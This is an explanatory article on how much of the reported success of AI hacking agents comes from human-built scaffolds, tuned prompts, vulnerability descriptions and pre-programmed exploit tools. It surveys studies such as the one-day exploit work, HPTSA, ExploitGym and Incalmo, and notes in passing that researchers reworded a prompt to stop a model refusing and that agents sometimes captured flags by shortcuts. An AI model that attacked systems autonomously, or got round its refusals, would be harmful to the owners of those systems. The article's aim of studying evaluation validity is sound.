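# Evaluator-built scaffolds and tuned prompts in tests of AI hacking agents: how much of the result is human work?

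## How can human work be built into a test of an autonomous hacking agent?

Tests of AI hacking agents measure whether an AI system can break into software without a person directing it. AI companies, universities and government institutes run them to judge what a new system could do if misused, and security firms run them to show what their products can do. Before such a test starts, people write instructions for the system, connect it to tools and often set the order of its steps. They may do this while looking at the test tasks. The score therefore reflects both the AI's ability and the work of the people who prepared it.

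### The agent and what surrounds it

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to open web pages and run programs for it. An agent is a language model that such software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a test built on real flaws in web applications, used one agent of this form. In each round, the model chose an action based on what was in its memory, and the result was added to that memory. The researchers stopped every agent after 30 rounds.

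The scaffold is everything around the model: prompts, tools, memory and the code that controls the loop. Many authors call this the "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses that word only for the loop that calls the model, handles its tools and decides when to stop. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus a scaffold, the software that equips the model with tools. An evaluation of "an agent" therefore tests a model and a scaffold working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A plain agent is a general-purpose one, such as a coding assistant, with ordinary tools and no prompts or code written for security work.

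Elicitation means work done after training to get a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another. The aim is to bring out latent capability, an ability that the model has after training but does not show under a simple prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, advises third-party evaluators of AI in *Best Practice* (2026). It warns that too little elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate a model, and that elicitation can also overfit, meaning that it fits the particular test items rather than the ability behind them.

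### One task, from set-up to score

Suppose researchers build a small website where library members book study rooms. The page that displays a booking checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the booking belongs to that visitor. The researchers hide a secret string, the flag, in the administrator's private booking, and the agent has to find and return it. Security people call this format capture the flag, and it suits automatic scoring because a program can check the string.

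Real tests look much like this. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, used the 104 web tasks in a benchmark from the security company XBOW. For each task, their software started the target in an isolated container, planted a new random flag, gave the agent the web address and set a spending limit (75 cents in the main comparison). It counted the task as solved only if the flag appeared in the transcript, the full record of the run.

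In the simplest version of the library test, the agent gets an address, a goal and a command line. It has to find out what the site does, suspect a flaw, test for it and exploit it to get the flag. Building the site also takes human work, sometimes a lot. Zhu and colleagues needed between 5 and 24 hours per flaw to set up the application and reproduce a working attack. That work creates the problem, while the additions described next solve parts of it for the agent.

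The first way is through the choice of tools. A browser that stays logged in saves the agent from managing its session, and a program that lists every page of a site saves it some exploring. Evaluators have to make this choice in every test, and no option is neutral. Dhakal and colleagues ran even their plain agents on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of security tools.

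The researchers might next give the agent general advice, such as to plan before acting, to note what it has tried and not to give up early. This advice isn't specific to libraries or bookings and would suit many other tasks. More instruction doesn't reliably help. When Dhakal and colleagues gave the coding agent Codex two different security prompts, neither raised its score above what it achieved with its default prompt.

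The researchers could go further and add domain knowledge, such as a file on how web applications usually fail, with a paragraph that suggests checking whether one member can read another's records. Developers now package such material as "skills", files of instructions that an agent consults while working. In *SkillsBench* (2026), curated skills raised the average pass rate on cybersecurity tasks from 29.5% to 48.4%. When agents wrote their own skills, which was tried in three set-ups, their pass rates across the whole benchmark were 8 to 12 points lower than those of agents with no skills. This suggests that the gain came from the curators' knowledge. The cybersecurity figure rests on only seven tasks, though, and *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) found a much smaller effect on 15 hacking challenges, where a curated set raised the pass rate by 6.6 points to 84.4%. The pass rate there was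 already high without the skills, which left less room for improvement.

The researchers may also describe the flaw to the agent. Publicly known flaws have entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, each with a short public description. The CVE Program's *Key Details Phrasing* provides a template for these descriptions, with places for the type of flaw, the component, the product and version, the attacker, the impact and the "vector", meaning the inputs or processes needed to exploit the flaw. For the library site, a CVE description might read: "Missing authorization check in the booking page of RoomBook 2.1 allows remote authenticated users to read other members' bookings via the booking number." An agent given this description no longer has to find the flaw itself. Other descriptions reveal far less, since the template requires only the product's name and allows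 "unspecified vectors" where details are missing.

One-day and zero-day tests differ mainly in whether the agent receives a description of the flaw. A one-day flaw is public but still unpatched on the target, and a one-day test normally includes the description, as Fang and colleagues' 2024 study of one-day exploits did. A zero-day flaw is ordinarily one that is not publicly known, but tests often use the term more loosely. Zhu and colleagues chose 40 flaws that were already in the public catalogue and withheld the descriptions in their zero-day setting. They reported that agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the description and up to 25% with it. The gap is only a rough guide, because later auditors found validity problems in the original benchmark, which *CyberEvolver* (2026) cites as its reason for using a revised version. One of the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study did better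 without descriptions, because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one in the catalogue.

A zero-day prompt can still contain hints. Every task in CVE-Bench came with a list of eight acceptable kinds of attack and, where a goal required it, the administrator's username.

People can also fix the order of the agent's work in advance. Suppose the scaffold makes the agent open two accounts, list every page and compare what each account can see. The agent still sends the requests and reads the replies, but on the library site this procedure almost amounts to finding the flaw. Published systems use many kinds of fixed workflow. MAPTA, which Dhakal and colleagues examined, divides the job between a coordinator, a role that works in the sandbox and a role that validates the result. PentestGPT V2 estimates how hard a task is and searches through a tree of possible attacks. Both designs take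 over some of the planning that a plain agent would have to do, though neither contains the answer to a particular task.

Ready-made attack code also carries out the attack for the agent. For example, Zhu and colleagues gave one team of agents sqlmap, a program that automatically finds and exploits a common type of database flaw.

The last addition, a task-tuned prompt, is the hardest to see from outside. This is a prompt that somebody wrote or revised with knowledge of the tasks on which the agent is scored. The agent fails on the library site, and the researchers read in the transcript that it logged in, looked at its own booking and moved on. They add the line "Pay attention to numbers in web addresses" to the prompt, and the second run succeeds. A reader who saw only the final prompt would take this line for general advice. The history of revisions would show that it was added in response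 to the failure, but studies need not publish that history.

For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record every change and its effect, and to tune prompts on one set of test items and report results on another. It ranks failing to separate these sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Tasks that people don't see while developing the prompts and scaffold are called held-out tasks.

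A model can also revise the agent's prompt. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), a model received the record of a failed capture-the-flag attempt and wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, which the software added to the agent's opening message. No person chose those hints, but people designed the procedure and wrote its template, so this method reduces the human work without eliminating it.

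### What "no human touched the run" leaves out

Now the researchers start the agent and leave the room. It logs in, opens its own booking, tries other booking numbers and prints the flag. The transcript contains no human message after the first one. This could happen in the barest version of the test or in one where the agent knew the type of flaw, the page and the input before it began. Either run counts as one solved task, completed without human intervention during the run. In the assisted version, though, people had already made the decisions that required the most insight. Such problem-solving is a hidden human contribution when it is part of the set-up but the headline result credits it to the model.

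A study from outside hacking shows how easily human work can be built into a test. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on selecting training data for other models. Given an open prompt, the agents mostly adjusted proportions and thresholds within one kind of strategy. The researchers then wrote a scaffold that required the agent to cite a published method, implement it and adapt it in each round. Under that rule, an agent combined two known ideas into a selection method that beat published ones with a tenth of the data. The abstract says the agent composed this method "without human design input". That is a fair description of the run itself, since nobody told the agent which methods to combine, but the researchers wrote the rule that made it look for methods.

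An agent's score also depends on how evaluators count repeated attempts. Models behave differently from run to run, so evaluators often allow several attempts and report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5 twice through their 104 tasks. It solved 70 tasks (67%) in each run, 81 (78%) in at least one run and 59 (57%) in both.

An agent can submit a correct flag without carrying out the intended attack, for example by finding the flag exposed or remembering a published solution. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, checked the transcripts of 1,435 attempts by six models and found that only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark, came from a demonstrated exploit. Reading transcripts catches these shortcuts, but it is much less effective at revealing help given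 before the run, because an agent with a task-tuned prompt can still carry out a genuine exploit.

### Three claims that one score may support

People use results like these to support at least three different claims.

One claim is that the language model itself is capable. That claim should hold when the scaffold changes, but scores often change with it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, in which Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when only the scaffold changed. Six leading models using the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, *How good is your harness?* found that picking the best scaffold gained about as much as picking the best model. Neither test is about hacking, but the same problem applies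 to hacking tests. A claim about the model therefore needs a comparison. One option is an ablation, which is a rerun with one component removed or replaced. Another is the architecture residual, which is a specialised system's score minus that of a plain agent using the same model or the closest available one.

A second claim is that the whole system works. A captured flag is much more direct evidence for this claim, whoever did the thinking, because the system includes the scaffold and everything people put into it. A company choosing a security product mostly needs to know whether the system works. Someone worried about misuse also needs to know the uplift, which is how much more an attacker could do with the system than with the means already available.

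The third claim, that the system acts autonomously, can mean either that nobody intervenes during the run or that the system makes the important decisions itself. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, insists on the second meaning, under which carrying out predefined steps is automation, while autonomy requires adapting to situations the designers did not program. Mayoral-Vilches criticizes XBOW, whose AI system reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of flaws. XBOW advertised the system as fully autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches objects that staff reviewed the findings before submission and that people had designed the prompts, built in the attack tools and guided the decision logic. Mayoral-Vilches develops a competing system and so has a stake in the matter, but rates that system as semi-autonomous too.

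A single test can support some of the claims and not others. With the two-account workflow, the library agent runs unattended and the system works, but the agent makes few of the important decisions and its score is weak evidence about the model.

Evaluators and their critics disagree about how much preparation a fair test of the model allows. The AI Security Institute and other evaluators say that a test without thorough elicitation will miss abilities that a skilled attacker could draw out. Critics answer that a set-up fitted closely enough to its tasks measures the skill of the people who built it.

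## What did the one-day exploitation studies hand to their agents?

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an AI agent could break into real software through known flaws. The agent was built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and exploited 13 of the 15 flaws they tried. News reports credited the model. According to Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), agents equipped with GPT-4 could exploit most public vulnerabilities "simply by reading about them online". Later studies have only partly settled a dispute over what the agent read and what else it had to work with.

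### The study of April 2024

Fang and colleagues wanted flaws from real software because earlier tests of hacking agents had used toy websites and capture-the-flag exercises. They took 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper, choosing only reproducible flaws in open-source software. Most were in web applications, including several WordPress plugins, but the set also covered a tool for running containers and a Python package. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after November 6, 2023, when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised those.

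The scaffold was only 91 lines of code, including debugging and logging statements, on top of LangChain, a software library for building agents. The agent could use a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a file editor and web search, and it could retrieve the CVE description of the flaw. The prompt, which the researchers describe as detailed, ran to 1,056 tokens, or around 800 words. It included encouragement to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the full prompt, so they offered it only on request.

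The researchers tested ten models in this set-up and judged by hand whether each attack had worked. GPT-4 exploited 86.7% of the flaws at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 40% of its individual runs succeeded. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open ones, exploited none of the flaws. Neither of two widely used security programs, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited any either, although the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws.

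GPT-4's two failures had little to do with hacking skill. In the first, the agent could not operate the application's JavaScript menus. In the second, the flaw's detailed description was in Chinese, which the researchers thought might have confused an agent prompted in English.

Fang and colleagues then removed the descriptions and ran GPT-4 again. This time it identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of them (7% of the 15). They concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

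Their numbers only partly support this. If the description only pointed out the flaw, an agent that found the flaw itself should have exploited it about as often as one given the description. GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws with descriptions, but only one of the five it found without them. Five cases are very few, and an agent that uses steps on searching has fewer left for the attack. Still, the difference suggests that the description, or something the agent could look up using it, helped with the attack as well as the search.

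### How much of the problem a description removes

An attacker facing an unfamiliar web application has to work out what software it runs, guess what kind of flaw it might have, find the page or function that contains the flaw, write an input that exploits it, and check that the attack worked. A CVE description removes the first two steps and often shortens the others.

Zhu and colleagues print a complete vulnerability description in their paper on CVE-Bench, the test of 40 web application flaws. It names Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin for online courses, and gives the affected versions (up to 2.7.0) and the type of flaw, a missing permission check on several functions. According to the description, attackers can add, change or delete data without logging in. An agent with this text can ignore the rest of the WordPress site and does not have to try other kinds of attack, steal a password or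 choose a goal. It still has to find out which functions lack the check and what request to send them. That takes work, and the researchers themselves used the published patch to locate the vulnerable page.

Other descriptions contain most of the idea behind the attack, and the agent only has to carry it out correctly. For a flaw in Spin, a tool for building web services, the description includes the exact part of a web request that an attacker can manipulate. The agent first contacted the wrong port, then corrected the mistake, filled in that part of the request and succeeded. The description for a payroll system gives both the vulnerable file and the vulnerable parameter.

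A description also gives the agent a product name and a CVE number to search for, which lead quickly to security advisories, patches and sometimes finished exploits. Fang and colleagues' agent had web search, and The Register reported after hearing from Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, that such agents can follow the links in CVE descriptions. Access to this material could explain why GPT-4 did so much better with a description, even on the attack itself.

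So the fall from 87% to 7% measures how much the description helped one particular agent. Without it, that agent took slightly fewer steps on average (21.3 against 24.3), although its task had become much harder. Fang and colleagues saw it list several possible kinds of attack, choose one, and try variations on it without going back to the others. They had not built a planning module or sub-agents, and they expected that both would help. An agent that worked through the possible attacks more systematically would probably have lost less without the description, and one without web search might have gained less from having it. The experiment changed only the description, so it cannot show how large either effect would be.

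### Exploits that the agent could have copied

Ten days after the paper appeared, Chris Rohlf (2024), a security specialist, argued in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that the study did not support its title. He had objected to the same group's previous paper two months earlier in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. His new objection was mostly about web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue. Most were only a few lines long. An agent that could search the web could have found them too. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had served as "an intelligent scanner and crawler" that joined up existing material, and that the study did not show it writing exploits of its own.

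The researchers stressed that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that GPT-4 exploited nine of those (82%). That timing rules out memory as the source of those nine attacks, but it does not rule out a search during the run, which weakens one of the study's main safeguards.

Rohlf also gave GPT-4 only a CVE description. It failed because the description lacked a technical detail that the public exploits include. This is suggestive, but it is one informal attempt, and Rohlf does not mention giving GPT-4 tools or a running target so that it could work out the missing detail by trial and error.

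Fang and colleagues published no logs, code or prompts. Logs would have shown whether the agent opened the public exploits, but without them Rohlf could show only that it had the opportunity to copy. The missing material also makes some of the published figures hard to check. Fang and colleagues report that GPT-4, working without descriptions, found 55.6% of the flaws that postdate its training data. No whole number of flaws out of 11 gives that percentage. Five out of nine would, but a reader cannot tell which nine flaws those would be.

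GPT-4 cannot have copied every success from the public exploits that Rohlf found. If 11 of the 15 flaws had public exploits, four did not, and GPT-4 failed on only two flaws in total, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. One of them may be ACIDRain, an attack from the academic literature that uses carefully timed requests to cause errors in a shop's database. The agent may have had other help with that attack, because the user's instruction in the researchers' diagram of the system is "Hack this website using ACIDRain", which names the attack to use.

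Fang and colleagues had two good arguments for giving their agent the vulnerability description and a web search tool. The first is that a one-day flaw is public by definition, so a real attacker has the description too and can search the web. Many disclosures also don't include step-by-step instructions. If the aim is to learn what somebody could do with GPT-4 and a small scaffold, removing the description or the search tool would make the test less realistic.

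The other argument is that nine other models had the same framework, tools and descriptions and exploited none of the vulnerabilities. These aids were clearly not enough by themselves, so GPT-4 must have contributed something, but the comparison does not show what. Fang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 and the open models seemed much worse at using tools. A model that cannot operate a browser or a terminal will fail whether it has to invent an exploit or only adapt an existing one.

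In a fairly modest defence of the result, Kang told The Register that GPT-4 could carry out the steps of some attacks by itself, including attacks on flaws that open-source scanners missed. Rohlf could accept most of that. They disagreed about whether GPT-4 had also worked those steps out. A run with the description but without web search would have done much to settle this, but the paper does not report one. The 87% success rate is good evidence that GPT-4, given tools and public information, could turn a disclosed flaw into a successful attack, but weak evidence that it could devise the attack.

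### Taking the description away and adding specialists

The Illinois group next tried to make up for the missing description with a better scaffold. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) tested HPTSA, a system they first described in 2024, on 14 web flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers gave the agents no description of the flaws and made sure the agents did not look them up online, which Rohlf had pointed out as a possible route.

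HPTSA divides the work between several agents. A planner explores the site and decides what looks worth attacking. A manager then chooses among six specialists and passes on information from earlier attempts. Four specialists each handle one common type of web flaw, such as SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a site's database, or cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a site to run hostile code in other visitors' browsers. The fifth operates the ZAP scanner, and the sixth is a general web hacker.

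The researchers supplied a good deal of knowledge along with this structure. They searched the web by hand for documents on each type of flaw and gave every specialist its own small library. The documents listed in the appendix are general guides such as *Advanced SQL Injection* and *Web Hacking 101*, so they teach methods rather than give the answers to particular tasks. The researchers also customised the prompts for each flaw to provide "necessary information, such as a user account". Providing an account can be fair, since many real attackers have one, but it can also narrow the search. In one example the paper describes in detail, the account gave the agents access to the site's administration pages, and from there they found both of the site's flaws.

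The team of agents exploited 42% of the flaws at pass@5 and succeeded in 18% of single runs. The earlier one-day agent, run on the same flaws without a description, reached about half the team's pass@5 score, or roughly 21%. The same design scored 7% on the 2024 set, and the most obvious reason for the difference is the change of flaws. With the description, the single agent scored 1.8 times as high as the team, or about 75%. The description therefore raised the single agent's score by around 55 percentage points, compared with 80 on the earlier flaws. The team's better planning and additional expert knowledge recovered a little over a third of what the single agent lost without the description.

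The researchers ran three ablations to see where the team's score came from. The percentages below the first row are approximate, calculated from the ratios they report.

| Version of the system | Success in a single run | Success at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 18% | 42% |
| One generic agent in place of the specialists | about 9% | about 21% |
| Specialists without their documents | about 9% | about 34% |
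| Specialists called at random, without the planning structure | about 1% | about 7% |

All three parts mattered, and people had designed or chosen each of them. In the last row, where the specialists ran in random order, they did worse than the single agent working without a description. Deciding where to look and what to try was apparently the hardest part of the task, and a CVE description helps most with that part. The model made these decisions during the run, but within a structure that people had designed for the purpose. With only 14 flaws, each success moves the pass@5 score by about seven points, so the order of the middle two rows means little.

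Four of the 14 flaws had also been in the 2024 study, and two of them show what a better scaffold can and cannot replace. One, in the website management program flusity, let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into sending a request. Fang and colleagues had used this flaw to illustrate how their single agent got stuck on one type of attack when it had no description. The team of agents had a specialist for this type of flaw and exploited it. The other flaw was in alf.io, a ticket reservation system. GPT-4 had exploited it in 2024 with the description. The team failed because the attack depends on a web address that neither the site nor its public documentation mentions. Rohlf had observed that the attack seems to consist of a single request to that address, so nearly all the difficulty lay in knowing the address, which the team could not work out by planning.

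Human help did not always suit a newer model. When Zhu and colleagues put OpenAI's reasoning model o3 into the team, it scored 36% at pass@5, slightly below GPT-4. In 30% of attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the site, which led to many "not found" errors. Its prompt also differed slightly from GPT-4's, because the researchers had reworded the opening to prevent refusals.

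CVE-Bench, from the same university, tested its agents with and without the description. Its best scores were 25% with it and 13% without, a gap of 12 percentage points, compared with 80 in 2024. The two gaps are hard to compare because CVE-Bench used a different model (GPT-4o) and different flaws, and also counted attacks on flaws that the description did not mention. Its two best scores may also come from different agents, and the paper's introduction contradicts them by giving 13% as the best score *with* the description. Zhu and colleagues add that many descriptions are so brief that the agents still had to explore. Together, the three studies suggest that a description nearly always helps, but none of them provides a general estimate of how much.

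### What the tests of 2026 supply

Newer tests differ even more in what they give the agent. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is at one end, since it provides the flaw and the agent only has to write the attack. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and in the Linux kernel. For each task the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, build instructions, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. This input usually just crashes the program. The agent has to turn the crash into control over the program and use that control to read a secret flag.

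This is much more than a CVE description provides, but the researchers withhold the patch by default because it would reveal the cause of the flaw. When they derived a triggering input from a complete exploit, they cut the input down until it only set off the flaw. They also blocked the agents' web access, except for downloads needed to install software. This makes it much less likely that a successful agent found a finished exploit online.

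Wang and colleagues also used plain scaffolds. They ran each model in an ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, with a short common prompt and no special tools for exploitation. In May 2026 they reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), with one attempt and two hours per task. GPT-5.4 came next with 54, and no other model solved more than 15. Only Mythos Preview had the advantage of an additional file of instructions. The researchers report no run without it, so the file's contribution to the model's lead over GPT-5.5 is unknown.

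A success counted only if the agent used the flaw it had been given. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but they used a different flaw for 69 and 90 of these, respectively. Often this was a more useful flaw close to the one described. Sometimes an agent decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and looked for another elsewhere in the code. The strongest models could therefore find some usable flaws without being given them, though they had the source code to search.

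For its main results, ExploitGym helped the agents by switching off standard defences, such as the random placement of a program's code and data in memory. When the researchers switched these back on and repeated the successful tasks, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 still worked. The higher numbers therefore overstate what these models could do to a well-protected computer.

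Anthropic tested Mythos Preview by giving it 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, the kind of information that ExploitGym withholds. The model built working exploits from eight of them without human help. The patches saved it much of the search for each flaw, because a patch shows which lines the developers changed and can be a better guide to the flaw's location than a CVE description. The model still had to turn the patch into an attack, which has traditionally taken skilled people a long time. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

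Other tests give the agent little more than an address. The prompt in *Big Enough to Break Out* (September 2026) contains the target machine's name, operating system and network address, along with the goal, but no plan of attack. However, the three machines are public training targets, and full solutions to all of them have been published. A model may have seen these solutions in training, in which case the machine's name could help it much as a CVE number helps an agent with web search. The researchers acknowledge that a solved machine does not by itself prove that the agent reasoned its way in.

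In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) did not even give the agent the name of the flaw. They built 300 servers around 30 publicly known flaws and placed one or three secure services next to each vulnerable one, so the agent had to find out which one to attack. In the prompt, they told the agent that it was an experienced penetration tester with permission to attack, gave it two network addresses and asked it to gain remote control of the target. The agent had no web search and no database of flaws.

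Luo and colleagues designed the test this way because they thought earlier tests, particularly CVE-Bench, had told agents too much. The criticism is partly fair, since CVE-Bench told the agent in one task what format an uploaded file needed to have. Their other main example is less convincing. They treat CVE-Bench's instruction to upload data to a particular address in a particular format as help with the attack. But according to Zhu and colleagues, that address belongs to the system that grades the agent, and the agent uploads the data there to prove that it has already succeeded.

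Each agent had three attempts at each of the 300 servers, and one success was enough to count. The best of the 19 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, broke into 69.3% of the servers with one secure service and 68.7% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The weakest model, from September 2024, managed 12.0% and 10.7%. The newest model tested came out in December 2025, so the figures, published in June 2026, do not cover the models that led ExploitGym. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability also did better here (correlations of 0.89 and 0.83), which suggests that the model matters a great deal when every model gets the same short prompt.

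Although the prompt was short, the agents had powerful tools. They had two programs for identifying services, and they had Metasploit, which contains a large collection of ready-made exploits. Luo and colleagues describe these as general-purpose tools, and security testers do use them routinely. The models generally scanned the server, identified a service, searched Metasploit for a matching exploit and ran it. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a flaw in a program called Langflow that became public three months after the model's training data ended. The researchers present this as a model exploiting a flaw that was new to it, and they acknowledge that it worked only because Metasploit already contained the exploit.

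Rohlf suspected in 2024 that GPT-4 had similarly relied on existing exploits, taken from the web rather than from Metasploit. This time the records of the runs are detailed enough to show the agents using such exploits. Choosing the right exploit and setting it up correctly still took skill, and mistakes in using the tools caused 42% of the failures. Another 46% came from the tools' limits. Luo and colleagues say the agents could not exploit one of the flaws in Apache OFBiz, a business application, because Metasploit had no exploit for it.

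## What if the tools carry out the attack steps themselves?

The agents in Luo and colleagues' test still had to choose a ready-made exploit and set it up themselves. With some scaffolds, the model instead names a step, such as breaking into a certain machine, and code that people wrote beforehand picks the exploit and runs it. Incalmo, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, is a clear example (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025).

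Incalmo attacks whole networks rather than single machines. In such an attack, an intruder breaks into one computer, uses it to reach others that outsiders cannot contact directly, and continues until it gets to something valuable. Companies hire "red teams", human experts who imitate attackers, to test their networks this way. The work is slow and expensive, and Singer and colleagues wanted to automate it.

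### One cycle of an attack

The worked example copies the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The attackers got in through a publicly known flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications. They found passwords in a plain text file on a web server and used them to take data from 48 databases. The simulation has two web servers with the same flaw, one of which holds a file of database credentials, and 48 database machines on a separate network.

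At the start, the model receives a goal (get into critical machines and copy out all critical data), the address range of the outer network, and 147 lines of documentation on Incalmo's functions. It replies with a few lines of Python. In the example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 first checked which machines it controlled and found one. It then requested a scan of the outer network. Incalmo's code turned the request into commands for a standard network scanner, ran them, read the output and reported two web servers.

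Next, the model sent a request to move to one of these servers. The code looked up the server's flaws, took a matching exploit from its own database and ran it. When the model sent a request to search the captured server, the code went through the usual directories and returned 48 sets of credentials. The model then sent requests to move to a database machine, search it for data and transfer the file found there. It repeated these steps for the other databases and had all 48 files 54 minutes after the start.

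Singer and colleagues call the programs that carry out the five tasks "task agents", although the standard versions contain no language model. Each agent handles one task.

| Task the model can name | What the human-written code does |
|---|---|
| Scan a network | Runs two standard scanners to find services and flaws |
| Move to another machine | Finds a suitable exploit in Incalmo's database and runs it |
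| Gain higher privileges | Does the same, for flaws that give more control over a captured machine |
| Search a machine | Looks through common directories for data and credentials |
| Copy data out | Finds the shortest route back to the attacker's machine and sends the data along it |

Two services support the model and the task agents. One keeps a record of every known machine, service and credential, and updates it after each task. The other uses this record to list possible routes to a given machine. Incalmo has about 8,000 lines of Python in total, compared with 91 lines for the scaffold in Fang and colleagues' study of one-day vulnerabilities.

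### Access to a problem, or the answer to it

Every agent needs tools, so using them isn't by itself a reason to discount a result. A tool gives access if it lets the model see or do something but leaves the model to work out what to do. A terminal is the clearest example. A tool contains a solution step if someone has already worked out that step and built it into the tool.

On the library site described earlier, a browser gives the agent access to the booking pages. But a function called "read another member's booking" contains the solution, because it tries other booking numbers automatically. An agent could capture the flag by calling this function without suspecting that the site had a flaw.

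These kinds of tool differ in what the model has to supply. To exploit the Struts flaw from a terminal, the model must recognise the software, know or look up the flaw, and write a complicated web request. Through Incalmo, it names the machine to attack from and the machine to attack. Anthropic's later phase-by-phase comparison of attacks on the Equifax network lists the source of knowledge for the break-in as "Pre-programmed by toolkit", meaning that this step required no domain knowledge from the model.

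Many tools fall somewhere in between. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) describes a system with "predefined attack actions", including individual Metasploit exploits. The researchers wrote the structure of each command in advance and left only details such as the target to fill in, because general-purpose models lacked knowledge of specialised tools and made mistakes when writing commands. The system still has to choose the right action for the target, but it no longer has to work out the command's structure.

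Researchers can reasonably supply ready-made exploits if they only want to test whether a model can find its way through an unfamiliar network, since this keeps other difficulties out of the test. But if the headline claim is that the model exploited the servers, it hides the human work that went into the exploits.

### 37 networks against three

To test Incalmo, Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They counted a network as a success if the system obtained at least one critical asset, meaning a key machine or sensitive data, in at least one of five trials. This standard is generous, because a system that obtains one of the 48 database files in the Equifax network in a single trial gets the same credit as one that obtains all 48 in every trial.

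Using Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. The same model succeeded in only three through an ordinary command line, with a prompt the researchers had written with an expert at a leading AI company. Incalmo obtained more assets than this shell agent in 37 networks and the same number in the other three. Its successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

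Since both systems used the same model, the 34 extra networks came from what people had built around it. The wording of the prompts probably explains little of the gap. In an earlier version of the study, which covered ten networks, the prompts for Incalmo and the shell agent opened with the same sentence, set nearly the same goal, and differed mainly in the tools they described.

To see how agents failed without Incalmo, the researchers also compared the agents' commands with a reference solution they had worked out for each of the ten networks. Agents with only a command line completed 1% to 30% of the steps. In the two networks that the researchers analysed command by command, 47% to 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the attack, such as attempts to guess passwords or exploit services that had no flaw. Of the relevant commands, 6% to 41% contained errors. A badly configured scan could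 miss a flaw, and the model would then abandon the machine instead of correcting the scan.

These failures suggest that Incalmo does not leave all the planning to the model. Choosing irrelevant commands is a planning mistake, and Incalmo prevents much of it by offering only five kinds of action, all useful in these networks. Its designers did part of the planning when they chose those five. However, they based their choice on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques from the research organisation MITRE, so it was not specific to the benchmark.

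The researchers also ran Caldera, a MITRE program that chooses among more than 1,000 ready-made attack actions without a language model. It largely failed as well, which suggests that the model's decisions in Incalmo mattered. But Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those decisions. A cleaner test would keep Incalmo's five tasks and replace the model with a fixed rule, such as scanning everything within reach, attacking whatever it finds and searching each captured machine. If that rule succeeded on nearly as many networks, the model would deserve little credit for the 37.

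### Taking Incalmo apart

Singer and colleagues ran their ablations on ten networks. Changing the model made a fairly small difference. Ten models each succeeded in six to nine of the networks. In the earlier version of the study, small models with Incalmo did better than larger models without it in nine of the ten. This is useful for building a cheap red-teaming system but less so for comparing models, because the scaffold hides much of the difference between them. Results varied far more between models in Luo and colleagues' test, where the models had only a short prompt and general tools.

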